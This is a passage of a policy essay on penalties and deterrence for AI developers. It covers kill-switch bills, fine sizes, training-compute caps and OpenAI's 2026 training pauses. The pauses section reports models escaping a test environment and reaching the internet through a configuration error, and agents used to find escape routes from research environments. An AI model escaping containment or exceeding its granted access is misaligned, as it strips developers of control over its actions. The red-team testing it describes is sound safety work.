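The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). OpenAI's revenue was about $109 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If a model added more than $20 million a day to OpenAI's profit, defying the order would be cheaper than obeying it, unless the government had another way to enforce it. The bill covers only systems that earned at least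 $500 million in the previous year. If a new model counts as a new system, it would be exempt in its first months, when a lead over rivals is most valuable.

In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed penalties that rise with repeated violations and with global revenue. One option it listed was a power to ban a developer's next models until the developer had corrected a violation, which could be as simple as a missing evaluation. That would be a strong deterrent in a race because it would impose the delay that the developer broke the rule to avoid.

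The draft bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress appears to be narrower. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it was likely to soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly hurt over 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Such a power could prevent a disaster that someone foresees, but it would pose no threat to a developer that skipped safeguards without causing one. The high threshold does protect developers from arbitrary orders, a real concern after the events of June.

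Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who release unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Penalising individuals avoids the problem of the company's ability to pay, but deterrence still depends just as much on detecting violations.

### A cap on training compute

The nearest equivalent of the Federal Reserve's asset cap on Wells Fargo would be a limit on how much compute a developer could use to train models until it had repaired its safety controls. This limit would work much faster than the asset cap, which took years to become expensive for the bank. If rivals double their training compute every year, a developer that started level with them would have half their compute after a one-year freeze and a quarter after two years.

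A cap on training compute would be harder to police than a bank's asset cap, because no regulator receives reports on training comparable to those banks file. A developer could move work into activities the cap did not count, or get more out of the same amount of compute. If the regulator imposed the cap by mistake, the developer might never catch up with its rivals. Such a cap makes most sense after a proven violation, with clear conditions for lifting it.

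### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026, although nobody had fined it. In August, Heath's (2026) *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited as reasons the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities.

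In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found ways out that OpenAI had not known about, and OpenAI then fixed them.

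These pauses suggest that something other than a fine can slow a developer in a race. The second may have cost OpenAI hundreds of millions of dollars, by the estimate above. Investors still put in $11 billion five weeks after it ended, although at a lower valuation than the company wanted. But the pauses followed incidents that had embarrassed OpenAI and exposed it to lawsuits, so the threat of legal action may have contributed. They were also short, and OpenAI kept selling its existing models. They are much weaker evidence of what a developer would do if caution cost it $14 billion and nobody outside the company knew of the danger.

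Outsiders also have little evidence of how well the repairs worked. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

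Anthropic's request for binding rules fits the race model. A developer that would prefer to be careful gets a payoff of 0.75 in an unregulated race and 1 if a rule makes its rivals careful too, so it can support the rule out of self-interest. Less flattering explanations are that the draft bill would override some state laws, which would suit Anthropic, and that the company helped write limits that would apply to itself, as The News points out. It is harder to accuse Anthropic of trying to burden start-ups, because its framework exempts companies that earn $500 million or less a year from AI and spend $1 billion or less on AI research.

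In Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argues that the risks will remain without measures that "actually change the incentives that companies face". Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt catastrophically risky models, along with rules on liability (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

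### Too much deterrence, and moving abroad

Fines on this scale would make court errors very costly and could deter harmless releases. Suppose a careful developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a court will wrongly find its release unlawful. A $56 billion fine then adds $1.1 billion to the expected cost of the release, and the developer may abandon a harmless model that would have earned less than that. This risk is greatest for vague duties, such as an obligation to take "adequate" precautions. A developer that tells the truth and obeys orders has much less reason to fear a large fine for lying about a test or defying an order to stop.

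Opponents also warn that developers will move to countries with weaker rules. The risk depends on what the rule restricts. A developer has to obey the EU's rules to sell its models in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, so moving achieves little unless it also gives up that market. A limit on training compute is easier to escape, because a developer can train in one country and sell in another. To prevent this, the limit would also have to apply to the sale of models trained with more compute than it allows, wherever they were trained.

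A national rule also leaves foreign rivals free to continue. In the race model, a developer gets nothing if it obeys and its rival doesn't. That is a good argument for international agreement, and for applying the same rule to every model sold in a country. It is a weaker objection to penalties for lying to regulators or hiding incidents, because a developer can tell the truth without slowing down.
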